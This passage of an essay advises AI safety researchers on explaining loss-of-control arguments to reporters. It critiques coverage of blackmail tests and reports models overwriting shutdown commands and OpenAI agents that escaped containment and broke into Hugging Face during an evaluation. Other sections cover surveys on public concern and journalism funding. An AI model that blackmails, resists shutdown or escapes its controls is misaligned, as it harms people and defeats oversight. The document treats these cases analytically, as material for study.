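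iAfrica made a different mistake. It wrote that most models chose blackmail "despite having potential alternatives", when the team had designed the test to close off nearly all of them. Each report corrects the other, but few readers will have seen both.

*When AI Goes Rogue* (Harvey, 2025) ran on the website eWeek under a headline saying that all AI models will resort to blackmail "if need be". Harvey opens by saying that models with email access "straight-up resort to blackmail" when somebody threatens to shut them down. This opening leaves out the affair and the lack of alternatives, which makes blackmail sound like something any office assistant might do under ordinary conditions.

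Six days after Nolan's article, Fortune (2025) published a piece about the earlier test on Claude Opus 4. It opens by describing how the model "lashed back by blackmailing an engineer" under threat of being unplugged. Readers can't tell from that sentence that the engineer didn't exist. Researchers can make this mistake harder to make by attaching the caveat to the noun the reporter needs, as in "a fictional executive." That phrase is more likely to survive editing than a later sentence explaining that the scenario was invented.

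### The objection that the test was rigged

Summerfield and his colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do. A story in which blackmail is the only way to succeed shows that a model can produce blackmail, but not how often it would do so in a less contrived situation. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers collected impressive anecdotes and unknowingly prompted the animals. They also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being one.

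wendywee, in *Not a Mastermind*, quotes a similar explanation from Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist. The prompts gave the model the role of an advanced AI under threat and dropped ample hints about blackmail, which very likely called up similar stories from its training data. Edwards (2025), in *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?*, calls such results "design flaws dressed up as intentional guile".

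Invented stories sometimes affect a model's behaviour. In its May 2025 safety report on Claude 4, Anthropic described an early version of the model that sometimes mentioned Jones Foods, a fictional chicken company from an earlier Anthropic experiment. About 150,000 transcripts of that experiment had ended up in the training data without the instructions that explained the fiction. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the transcripts had affected the model's behaviour more broadly.

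The team replied that it had set out to find out what an agent does when it meets an obstacle and has no good way around it. Nolan quotes its warning that companies often give agents specific objectives and access to large amounts of information. The team also argued that one company's mistake was unlikely to explain why models from different developers behaved so similarly. In the 2026 follow-up, Lynch and colleagues call such findings early warning signs. They say how much a result matters for real use depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise and whether the model would act the same way outside a test.

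The critics are right that the percentages don't show how often models would resort to blackmail in ordinary use. That depends on how often such a situation arises and how often the model then responds with blackmail, and the tests measured only the second. If one task in a million resembled the test, a rate of 96% would mean about one case of blackmail in a million tasks. With 100 million tasks a day, that would still be 96 cases a day. The one-in-a-million and 100 million figures are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

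The comparison with an actor is less reassuring than it sounds, because an actor's gun is a prop, while a model with a real email account sends real emails whatever role it is playing. Knowing that the model was playing a role would help engineers fix the problem, but it wouldn't be much comfort to the person who received the email.

The runs without threats show that the models didn't send blackmail at random, but not whether a model was pursuing its task or completing a familiar plot. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, such as one about which dessert to recommend.

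A less dramatic experiment is probably better for explaining why a system might avoid a shutdown. Researchers told models to shut themselves down partway through a series of maths problems, and the models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. This evidence is disputed too, because Summerfield and colleagues think such results may only show a model wavering between contradictory instructions. But the example doesn't involve an affair, and it is much closer to the satnav example.

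Test results also go out of date. Lynch and colleagues say Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but The Jerusalem Post reported in May 2026 that the company still considers the problem unsolved. A researcher who mentions the 96% figure should name the model and the year.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most useful event for a researcher explaining these steps took place in July 2026, during OpenAI's internal evaluations of its models' cybersecurity abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the evaluation. Most of the activity came from an unreleased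 research model, and OpenAI called the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

Several organisations investigated the break-in. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report in August, and Fortune (2026) reports that two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published 91 pages the same day. Hugging Face published its own account, and OpenAI (2026) said that CrowdStrike, a security company, was helping it confirm what the models had done. OpenAI, whose models broke in, and Hugging Face, whose systems they broke into, agree that it happened, so a reporter doesn't have to take an AI safety researcher's word for it.

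OpenAI had asked the outside groups to examine only 7 to 13 July, which was an important limit on their work. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the behaviour behind the break-in had first appeared in May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The public mostly has OpenAI's own account of those earlier weeks.

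Accounts of the agents' motive differed somewhat. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's data for answers to a benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI said they had acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", without malice, and Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's August analysis gave more weight to the agents trying to work out how the test was scored than to their trying to steal the answers.

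Researchers should expect this sort of revision. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that public reporting fails if claims are changed silently, but not if corrections are dated. A researcher who gave a reporter the July explanation should send them the August one.

The incident answers "keep it confined" much better than a story about a cave. The reporter can read the developer's own admission that its agents got past their limits. The missed warnings also bear on "we would notice", because people had noticed some of the signs and still didn't stop the behaviour in time. And OpenAI concluded, according to CyberScoop, that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security, which supports the step about unintended goals. A researcher could offer the reporter this:

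> In July, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could hack. The agents got past the controls meant to contain them and broke into another company, which wasn't part of the task.

None of this shows that a superintelligence would defeat humanity. The agents were taking a hacking test with their safeguards turned down, so even this event was partly artificial. They broke into computers, which human criminals do every day, and people discovered it, investigated it and published the results within weeks. A sceptic could call it a warning that allows people to improve their controls. The case for a permanent loss of control still depends on the argument about a large gap in capability, which no incident so far has tested.

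### A resignation

In September 2026, the news was about one person's judgement of AI risk. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes his claim that AI's own builders sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". EURweb's *AI Researcher Quits Anthropic with Chilling Warning* reported that his post had over 100 million views.

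A resignation is easy to report because it involves a named person, a date and a dispute with an employer, and readers can follow it without knowing how engineers train AI. It is also fairly good evidence that insiders mean what they say. Coxon gave up his job. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. A reporter who suspects that these warnings are marketing has to explain why the two would promote their own company in a way that damages it.

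The resignation is weak evidence about how AI could escape control. A reporter who doubts that people would lose to a superintelligence learns only that Coxon disagrees. He may know things that outsiders don't, but resigning doesn't reveal them. He also reports fears that colleagues expressed in private, which a reporter can't easily check. And people who leave over a danger are likely to be among the most worried.

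Some of the coverage introduced new errors. Coxon wrote that Anthropic was "locked in a race to get there first". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* changed this to say that the company wants to be the first to build an "uncontrollable" system, which no company wants. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) explained self-improvement as an agent finding and fixing problems in its own code, which encourages readers to think of AI as a list of instructions again.

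EURweb, which mostly covers entertainment, was more careful than either. It told readers that the superhuman systems Coxon described were a prediction, not a description of today's AI, and that the 10% was Hubinger's personal estimate, not Anthropic's. Generalist reporters can draw these distinctions when their sources provide them.

Coxon said on CNN that there was no risk of extinction right now, because current models aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people to that extent. A researcher who gets a call about a resignation could start there, since the natural next question is what would have to change for that risk to arise. Coxon's resignation prompted NPR's AI team to go back to explaining the basics, so a reporter who calls about him may well have room for one step of the argument.

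Coxon also said that OpenAI's agents had hacked outside systems "entirely of their own accord". That leaves out that OpenAI was testing their hacking at the time.

### A checklist for offering evidence

A careful reporter will eventually ask most of the questions below. If the researcher answers them unprompted, the story may be a little less dramatic, but it is also less likely to be discredited later.

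| Question | Blackmail tests | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| What was the system told? | To promote American industry; that the company was replacing it; that appeals would fail | To complete a cybersecurity evaluation, which didn't include attacking Hugging Face |
| How often did it happen? | 79% to 96% of runs for four well-known models; 1% to 12% for three others in adapted versions | One break-in, with warning signs since May; no rate available |
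| What was artificial? | The company, the people, the emails and the lack of alternatives | The evaluation and the reduced safeguards, but not the break-in |
| Who checked it? | Anthropic and its collaborators ran the tests, an AI model helped score them, and the code is public | OpenAI, Hugging Face, and two outside groups for one week in July |
| Which verbs fit? | "Sent a threatening email" | "Got past the controls" |

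Knowing what instructions a chatbot was given can change a story about its behavior. Common Dreams described Google's chatbot Gemini as "appearing to plot behind the scenes" because it wouldn't say how it knew about a user's earlier conversations. According to a social media post included in the article, the logs contained instructions to hide this. If so, the chatbot was following instructions, and the complaint belongs with whoever wrote them.

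Journalists need the number of runs behind a failure rate as well as the percentage. Lynch and colleagues ran each model 20 times in their 2026 scenarios. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work in 11 runs, or 55%, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval is about 34% to 74%. The researchers had also searched for scenarios likely to produce failures, and had adjusted this one partly by testing it on Gemini. In 12 of the 20 runs, the model wrote that it might be in a test. The researchers warn against using such figures to rank models.

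Reporters can check a verb by asking whether a log could record the action. A log can record that a model sent, copied or deleted something, but not that it "lashed back". Reporters also like to quote the reasoning that models write. In the blackmail tests, Grok 3 Beta wrote that using the affair would be "risky and unethical" and then used it anyway. "Wrote" is the accurate verb here because researchers dispute how well this text reflects the process that produces the action.

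Wording that makes an AI sound innocent can also claim too much. Fortune told readers that the AI which broke into Hugging Face "didn't know it was hacking", which is as much a guess about its mind as saying it meant harm. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, human-like wording hardly changed opinions, but people who read the packet of warnings described a chatbot in more human terms afterwards. A reporter who has just heard about a break-in may therefore add a motive even if the researcher was careful not to, so the researcher may want to ask how the reporter plans to describe what the agents did.

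## Teaching the subject before the interview

A reporter who first meets the argument in an interview has to learn it and question it at the same time. Books, courses and films can teach some of it beforehand. They can spend hours presenting the steps in a sensible order, and the reporter can go back over any step that didn't make sense. But nobody is there to notice which steps the reporter missed, so the researcher still has to find that out in the interview.

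### A research institute turns to explaining

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reorganised itself around this kind of teaching. Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. He had assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, but later decided that he was completely wrong, and around 2003 he moved the institute to work on making such systems safe. In 2020 Soares wrote that MIRI's latest research push had "largely failed", and in 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research.

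MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and it had found outsiders more receptive than it expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their probability of doomsday. Both show interest in the subject, but Schumer could have asked his question without knowing the reasoning behind such an estimate.

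Lisa Thiergart, a colleague whose dissent MIRI printed in a footnote, accepted a short-term push on communication but thought research was the institute's greater strength. She wanted technical arguments, preferably backed by experiments, for government scientists, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies. She thought such arguments were scarcer than philosophical ones for the public. A science reporter who asks to see the paper also needs technical arguments.

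MIRI's May 2024 communications plan aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Most of its material would be basic, for policymakers, their advisers and the public. The plan divides this material into "wave" content, such as talk shows and social media posts, which follows the news, and "rock" content, such as books and websites, which should stay useful for years. Someone might hear a spokesperson on a talk show, look up the website or a book, and then subscribe to a newsletter. A researcher can similarly answer a reporter's question about today's news on the phone and send a link to an explanation written earlier.

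MIRI also wrote that teaching a good writer about the risk is easier than teaching someone who already shares its views to write well. One of the people it hired that year had taught high school English for 19 years. Teachers practice every day at noticing what a class hasn't understood, but he found the new job harder than it sounds. His colleagues insisted on precision, and when the team wrote more engagingly, they worried that readers would suspect a sales pitch.

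He thought the main obstacle was apathy, as it had been in his classroom. Apathy is a different problem from inferential distance, and a reporter who calls with questions probably isn't apathetic. He had taught for 19 years but still had the curse of knowledge, and he expected MIRI's proposals to seem as logical to readers as they did to the staff. As examples of plain fact, he listed water flowing downhill, uranium going critical in a large enough pile, and powerful AI pursuing goals incompatible with human survival. Readers learned the first as children and may remember the second from school, but the third is the conclusion of a disputed argument.

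### Bluntness and moderation

Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic and to protect its credibility. In the plan, MIRI gives three reasons for refusing. Other organisations already take the moderate approach, and MIRI says many of their staff privately share its views but say something weaker in public. Audiences are tired of political messages and know when someone is manipulating them. And a weaker warning won't persuade governments to take measures as drastic as the ones MIRI wants. MIRI accepts that some people may stop inviting its spokespeople.

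The claim about private agreement is hard for outsiders to check. The point about drastic measures matters to a campaigner, but much less to a researcher who only wants a reporter to understand the argument. The point about manipulation applies to both, because reporters hear rehearsed messages regularly in their work.

Some of the people who argued for moderation share MIRI's worry. One of them wrote on LessWrong that calling extinction nearly certain sounds crazy to newcomers and gives opponents an easy target. He wanted MIRI to say that experts are completely split, because he thought people would take that to mean roughly a 50% chance that everyone dies, which is alarming enough. A MIRI employee, speaking for himself, replied that "we're really not sure" would be dishonest coming from people who are sure. The critic answered that "we" could honestly mean humanity.

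They were partly arguing about different things, because "blunt" can describe how openly people state a belief or how strongly they hold it. A researcher who puts the risk at 10% can say so as bluntly as Yudkowsky says that everyone will die, and isn't understating their view. A researcher who expects extinction but tells a reporter only that AI "raises some concerns" is misleading the reporter. Either researcher can add that other experts disagree.

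Strong claims also put other people's credibility at risk. One reader of MIRI's strategy feared that if MIRI kept saying the technical problem was very hard, and companies then seemed to make progress on it, whether or not the progress was real, the public would stop listening to any warning about AI. Another reader thought MIRI should say what it believes anyway, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong.

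A sceptic who commented on the communications plan put the chance of extinction this century below 20%. He complained that MIRI relies on analogies and rarely predicts anything that would happen before the disaster. Someone replied that scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather in two months. Another reader pointed out that those scientists also forecast the climate of 2040 and 2070, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where to look for it beforehand. A reporter may well ask what we should see first if the argument is right. A speaker who claims near certainty needs a better answer than one who claims only a serious risk.

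Some people doubted that publicity was a good idea. In spring 2023, one writer on the Effective Altruism Forum urged AI safety researchers to accept almost every interview, because newcomers would remember little beyond "AI could kill us all" and wouldn't notice small errors. A critic feared that they would remember that AI will be powerful and forget that it is dangerous. He pointed out that people worried about AI had started DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. This is a serious objection to raising the alarm, but it is weak evidence about newspaper readers, because the founders knew the argument well and drew a different conclusion about what to do.

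### A book to read first

The 2024 plan proposed a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would have to omit. The book became *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its website holds the reference. Reporters usually start by asking about the off switch, which comes near the end of the argument. The book can first explain how engineers train AI, then discuss goals, and then who would win. Bateman's interview with Soares went well partly because Bateman had read the book.

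A 60,000-word book takes about four hours to read at 250 words a minute. A specialist may spend that time, but a regional reporter with one afternoon can't, and is better off with a single chapter on whichever step is missing. The book also argues that governments should stop this technology, and does so with more confidence than most researchers have. A researcher who recommends the book should mention this and say where they disagree. Sending *AI as Normal Technology* along with it would give the reporter the strongest opposing case.

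In March 2026, MIRI reported that the book had reached eighth and seventh place on the *New York Times* bestseller list, that *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* had named it among the best books of 2025, and that it was available in Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian, with more translations coming. US congressman Brad Sherman held up a copy during a hearing. MIRI also thanked its supporters, without whom the book might never have made the list, so the ranking partly reflects how well they organised. Sales also don't show what readers understood.

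Far more people will see the title than read the book. Like the 22-word statement, the six-word title gives the conclusion without the steps that lead to it, so a reporter who knows only the title still needs to learn the reasoning.

### Training reporters

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, an American nonprofit, runs a year-long programme for reporters. According to its *Fellowship* page, fellows take a full-time remote course on AI and journalism, with guest lectures and graded assignments, then attend a week-long summit and spend nine months as reporters in a newsroom. Past hosts include CBS News, *MIT Technology Review* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Fellows earn $75,000 to $120,000, and senior fellows earn up to $135,000.

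The course in summer 2027 will last nine weeks, or about 360 hours at 40 hours a week, which is more time than any researcher could give a reporter. Like a teach-back, graded assignments can also show which ideas a fellow has misunderstood, months before any story depends on those ideas.

Manifund's grant database entry *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* includes a review by Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom several of the Center's fellows had interviewed. He says they were often less experienced than their colleagues but asked better questions. He adds that they had read the paper, pressed him on its limitations and made far fewer factual errors than the average journalist he had dealt with. His account is useful because he was the person being interviewed, but he was also recommending a $10,000 grant to the Center. The Center chooses its fellows from a pool of applicants, so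 they might have been good without the course. In another review, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wonders whether people who want to do this work need fellowships.

The Center also supports working reporters. *Tarbell Center accepting AI fellowship applications* (Roush, 2026) describes grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for experienced journalists anywhere in the world. A larger scheme, announced in October 2026, will give newsrooms at least $10 million by the end of 2027. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) reports that Neely's team at NPR will get $250,000 and *Machine Gods*, a new show by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, will get $480,000. The scheme's priorities include "foundational explainers" and investigations of AI companies, lobbying and the effect of AI on jobs.

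### Who pays for the training

The objection to this is that people who worry about AI are paying for AI coverage. Manifund's database, which draws on public sources, lists about $26 million in grants to the Center since 2022.

| Funder | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23.1 million | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2.1 million | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $0.6 million | 2% |
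| Future of Life Institute | $0.15 million | 0.6% |

Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, manages the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. All four funders have ties to effective altruism or campaign on AI risk.

The funding became a public dispute in late 2025. NBC News had reported that OpenAI was making legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC that the reporter was a Tarbell fellow and that the institute helped fund Tarbell. OpenAI didn't object to the reporting itself. NBC quietly added a disclosure to the article.

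Cillian Crosson, who runs the Center, told Tani that Tarbell strictly separates funding from reporting and never directs coverage, assignments or angles. He thought it was telling that OpenAI attacked the funding instead of the facts. Coefficient Giving said it had no part in decisions about coverage. People at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company said that fellows answer to the newsroom's editors. Tani credits fellows with scoops, including some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. He still suggests that editors think twice, because so few people trust the media. His employer, Semafor, had ended its arrangement with a fellow after several weeks without publishing any of their work.

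The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* makes the objection at greater length. The conservative outlet reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. It didn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters, who also write a lot about harm. Most of the subjects it lists are present harms, such as deepfakes, cheating and the energy use of data centres. Only one, AI models that pursue their own ends while misleading users, is close to the argument about losing control of AI.

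The outlet has a better point about money. NBC took on its fellow in September 2025 and announced large layoffs in October. Even if no donor suggests a story, free labour on one subject can change how much a newsroom covers it. Shakeel Hashim, who works at the Center, estimated in early 2025 that only about 20 journalists in the world covered AI full-time. That sounds low, but if it was roughly right, the 16 fellows in that year's class were a large addition.

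A firewall around stories also doesn't affect who becomes a fellow. The Center says that it judges applicants on their journalism and their understanding of AI, not on ideology. But Tarbell Center's *Tarbell Fellowship 2025*, its call for applicants, said that ideal candidates "are concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". A year later, Tarbell Center's *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* called instead for people "thinking deeply about the implications". The new wording is more neutral, but the old wording probably influenced who applied for the 2025 fellowship. In a list of AI journalism's weaknesses, a Center employee writing in a personal capacity also included articles that dismissed talk of human-level AI as hype. When a reader objected, the employee conceded that sceptical coverage is legitimate.

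The label "AI critics" also leaves out some of the funders' interests. Tani describes Open Philanthropy as having ties to Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, so a reader might question a fellow's story about either company. The gift that OpenAI complained about makes up less than 1% of the listed money. NBC was right to disclose it, because the story was about that donor, but should have done so before anyone complained.

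In September 2026 the Center returned $28,650 it had raised through Manifund's website, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, a former colleague of Bankman-Fried who pleaded guilty to fraud. The Center is evidently willing to end a relationship that looks bad, but this one brought in about 0.1% of its funding, and doing without Coefficient Giving would be much harder. The conflict can also end more simply if readers pay the reporter instead. Understanding AI's *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom* announced that the newsletter's subscribers would now fund the salary of Kai Williams, a reporter whose work Tarbell had supported.

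Donors who fund some AI reporters also pay for a lot of AI safety research, so a researcher and a reporter may share a funder without knowing it. A researcher who depends on Coefficient Giving should say so when a Tarbell fellow calls, because readers might otherwise assume the two are independent. A fellow may also accept the argument's premises too easily, so the researcher can ask for the strongest objection the fellow has heard, as with any other reporter.

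### Money from the companies

AI companies pay for journalism too. The American Journalism Project's *The Product & AI Studio expands with renewed OpenAI support* (2026) announced a partnership worth over $5 million to help local newsrooms use AI, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is funding 13 Axios local newsletters in a three-year deal* describes another arrangement. The Lenfest Institute, which supports local news, runs a fellowship programme with Microsoft and OpenAI. Gazetteer SF's *San Francisco Standard is going ‘AI-native’* reports that one newsroom in the programme got $150,000, partly for an AI-powered app.

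These programmes pay newsrooms to use AI, not to report on its dangers, but a newsroom that depends on OpenAI's money also has a conflict of interest when it covers OpenAI. Funding from one side doesn't offset funding from the other, since the money usually goes to different newsrooms. A reporter who uses a chatbot every day may know well how it behaves without knowing how engineers trained it.

Other training focuses on ethics or on accountability for existing harms. The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds journalism, supports reporters who investigate how governments and companies use AI. The Poynter Institute trains newsrooms to use AI responsibly. Alex Mahadevan, who runs its AI lab, says in WUWM's *Why some journalists are adding AI to their toolkit* that reporters distrust the tools because earlier technology companies took away their audiences and AI companies trained models on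 their articles. Many reporters therefore come to an interview with a personal grievance against the industry. They may readily agree that AI companies are reckless, and a researcher could mistake that agreement for an understanding of the argument.

### Videos and films

Many readers have seen a video about AI, though few will take a course on it. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, makes the AI in Context videos. *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, about the *AI 2027* scenario, has over 10 million views. A second video, about the time xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler, has over 3 million. Some people watch more than once and many stop early, but the videos still reach far more people than any researcher could by phone.

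The team's two big successes had told a story and left out much of the argument. Viewers of the first may know what is supposed to happen in 2027 without knowing why an AI would do it. Afterwards, the team felt it had not been addressing its central message directly. It wanted to go through at least one whole argument for worrying about losing control of AI, and chose the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The presenter interviewed Soares for five hours, and the video also includes a congressman, a former Trump adviser and the team's own disagreements with the book.

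The third video didn't work for everyone either. One viewer liked it but thought it might be too technical for a general audience, and asked whether anyone had tested it with one. Another couldn't tell why the AI acted as it did, or how releasing a virus helped it stop its competitors. Both were commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers know the subject better than most people, yet the second viewer had missed the step about goals. A researcher could have explained that step again in an interview.

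The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* reached cinemas in March 2026, after screenings at the Sundance and SXSW festivals. Its director, Daniel Roher, tries to find out whether AI will turn out all right while he and his wife prepare for a baby. He interviews people with a wide range of views, including Yudkowsky. The baby gives the film an ordinary person with something at stake before any disaster has happened, which generalist reporters struggle to find. Roher also starts out new to the subject, so he can ask the questions a newcomer would.

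MIRI had no part in producing the film, though Roher's team interviewed two MIRI staff members. A reporter who treats ticket sales as a measure of public concern should know that MIRI urged its supporters to buy tickets for the opening weekend or book whole cinemas, and said it might help with the cost.

A reporter and their readers may now have seen the same film, so it is worth asking about before the call. If the reporter mentions Sable or the year 2027, the researcher can start from that scene, ask why the reporter thinks the AI acted as it did, and explain any step the answer leaves out.

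## Checking whether the explanation worked

A researcher who briefs a reporter can hope for four results: the reporter can restate the argument, the article states it correctly, readers understand it, and readers become more worried about AI. People often treat these as a single result and measure only worry, because they can do that with one question.

Worry can rise when the other three have failed and fall when they have succeeded. A reader who imagines a machine that is afraid to die has missed the argument but may well be frightened. Someone who follows all five steps may decide that people would keep control of the power supply, and worry less.

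Checking each result separately also helps to locate a fault.

| Result | How to check it | Likely fault if the earlier results were fine |
|---|---|---|
| The reporter can restate the argument | Teach-back | The explanation |
| The article states it correctly | The score sheet below | Cuts, or a quotation that came apart |
| Readers understand it | Ask a few newcomers to explain the article | A step the article takes for granted |
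| Readers worry more | Ask before and after, with a comparison group | Perhaps none, since they may disagree |

Testing an article on a handful of newcomers is enough to find a common misreading. If three in ten readers misunderstand the article, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five test readers will. Researchers have mostly studied what the last row of the table describes.

### The Harvard survey

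*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Soares presented the case from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments Kestin had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of about 180 people there, 129 answered the survey before the event and 113 afterwards. The researchers could match the before and after answers of 89 people.

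For the main question, people chose one of seven ranges for how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. Counting each answer as the middle of its range, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose much more, from 50% to 70%, but it could only move in jumps that size. Fifty-four people chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one the second time, and 6 chose a lower one.

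| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing about it before. Nine of the 15 relative newcomers moved up, while none of the ten experts did and two moved down. One would expect this if the talk taught newcomers something the experts already knew, but also if newcomers were the least equipped to question a confident speaker. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have got more out of the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models could be easier to align because they learn from human writing, but only two experts moved, which is too few to rule out most other explanations.

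The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and before anyone spoke, 93% already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed. People also gave their second answers just after hearing the speaker, in a room with others who had heard him, and some may have felt they were expected to give a higher number. Anonymous polling reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. The survey asked about earlier familiarity only after the event, so people who were surprised by the talk might have underrated how much they knew beforehand, which would exaggerate the pattern in the table.

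The survey had no control group. A second audience could have answered the same questions before and after a talk on something else, which would have shown how much people's answers change anyway. Soares also gave the talk, co-wrote the book and co-wrote the paper. The paper's limitations section openly discusses self-selection and social pressure but doesn't mention his three roles or the missing control group. His involvement is a good reason for somebody else to repeat the survey, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

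Nobody asked the audience to explain anything. Kestin and Soares report that confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale and by 0.80 among the relative newcomers, which they interpret as a sense of greater clarity. But people can feel clearer after misunderstanding something, and an attendee who went home sure that AI will come to hate us would have raised both averages.

### Three minutes of reading

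In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson reports a pilot study, probably from early 2025, with 100 participants in the United States. He recruited 80 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 20 from friends and family. Each participant read one of four short texts, with 25 readers per text. They spent an average of three minutes and one second on the whole task, including the questions and the payment details.

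He then asked whether the reading had "impacted your concern about catastrophic risks from AI", giving loss of control and human extinction as examples. The possible answers were less concerned, no change, and slightly, moderately or much more concerned. He also asked a matching question about support for federal regulation. About 79% said they were at least slightly more concerned, and 81% said they were more supportive of regulation.

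Wilson concludes that public concern is easy to influence, but his question's wording made that result likely. It offered three answers for being more concerned and only one for being less, and it asked people to judge how much their own concern had changed right after they read a one-sided text. Nobody read an unrelated text for comparison, and a fifth of the sample knew Wilson. The Harvard survey measured change better, because it asked people for an estimate each time and the researchers calculated the difference.

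| Text | Average time | Average change in concern (−1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts are worried | 1:37 | 1.52 |
| AI takes goals literally and needs means to reach them | 3:05 | 1.24 |
| A child hires an adult to run a huge company | 3:11 | 1.36 |
| A story in which people gradually lose control | 4:11 | 1.88 |

The text about goals explains most directly why a system might prevent a shutdown, "not because it wants to live, but to succeed at its assigned goal", yet it raised concern the least. The differences between the texts could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18), but a researcher who chose the text that raised the most concern would choose the story over this explanation.

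Wilson has since moved on to running workshops and told a commenter that he had no plans for a follow-up. One would be cheap, since he paid $125.71 for the 80 recruits, or about $1.57 each. He could have also asked them why an AI system might avoid being switched off.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Some editors think stories about extinction do damage even if readers understand them. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A reporter who agrees may decline to cover the subject.

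Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*. Each participant saw either five about existential risks, five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, five about benefits, or none. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

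The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants considered more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read. The paper's title is slightly more definite than its results. In the second experiment, people who saw the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of significance after correcting for the number of hypotheses. The difference disappeared in the third and largest experiment.

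This is decent evidence that readers can worry about two things at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the experiments don't show where institutions' funding, expertise and regulatory attention go. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can hide documented harms. That argument is hard to test because, as *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests, ChatGPT may have caused both the talk of extinction and the excitement about AI.

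The experiments also support measuring understanding separately. People rated a catastrophe as more possible after reading five headlines with their opening lines, which leave little room to explain how one would happen.

### Other tests of messages

Campaigners want to know which messages move people to act. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages on six themes (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). Each question showed four messages, and people picked the ones most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall.

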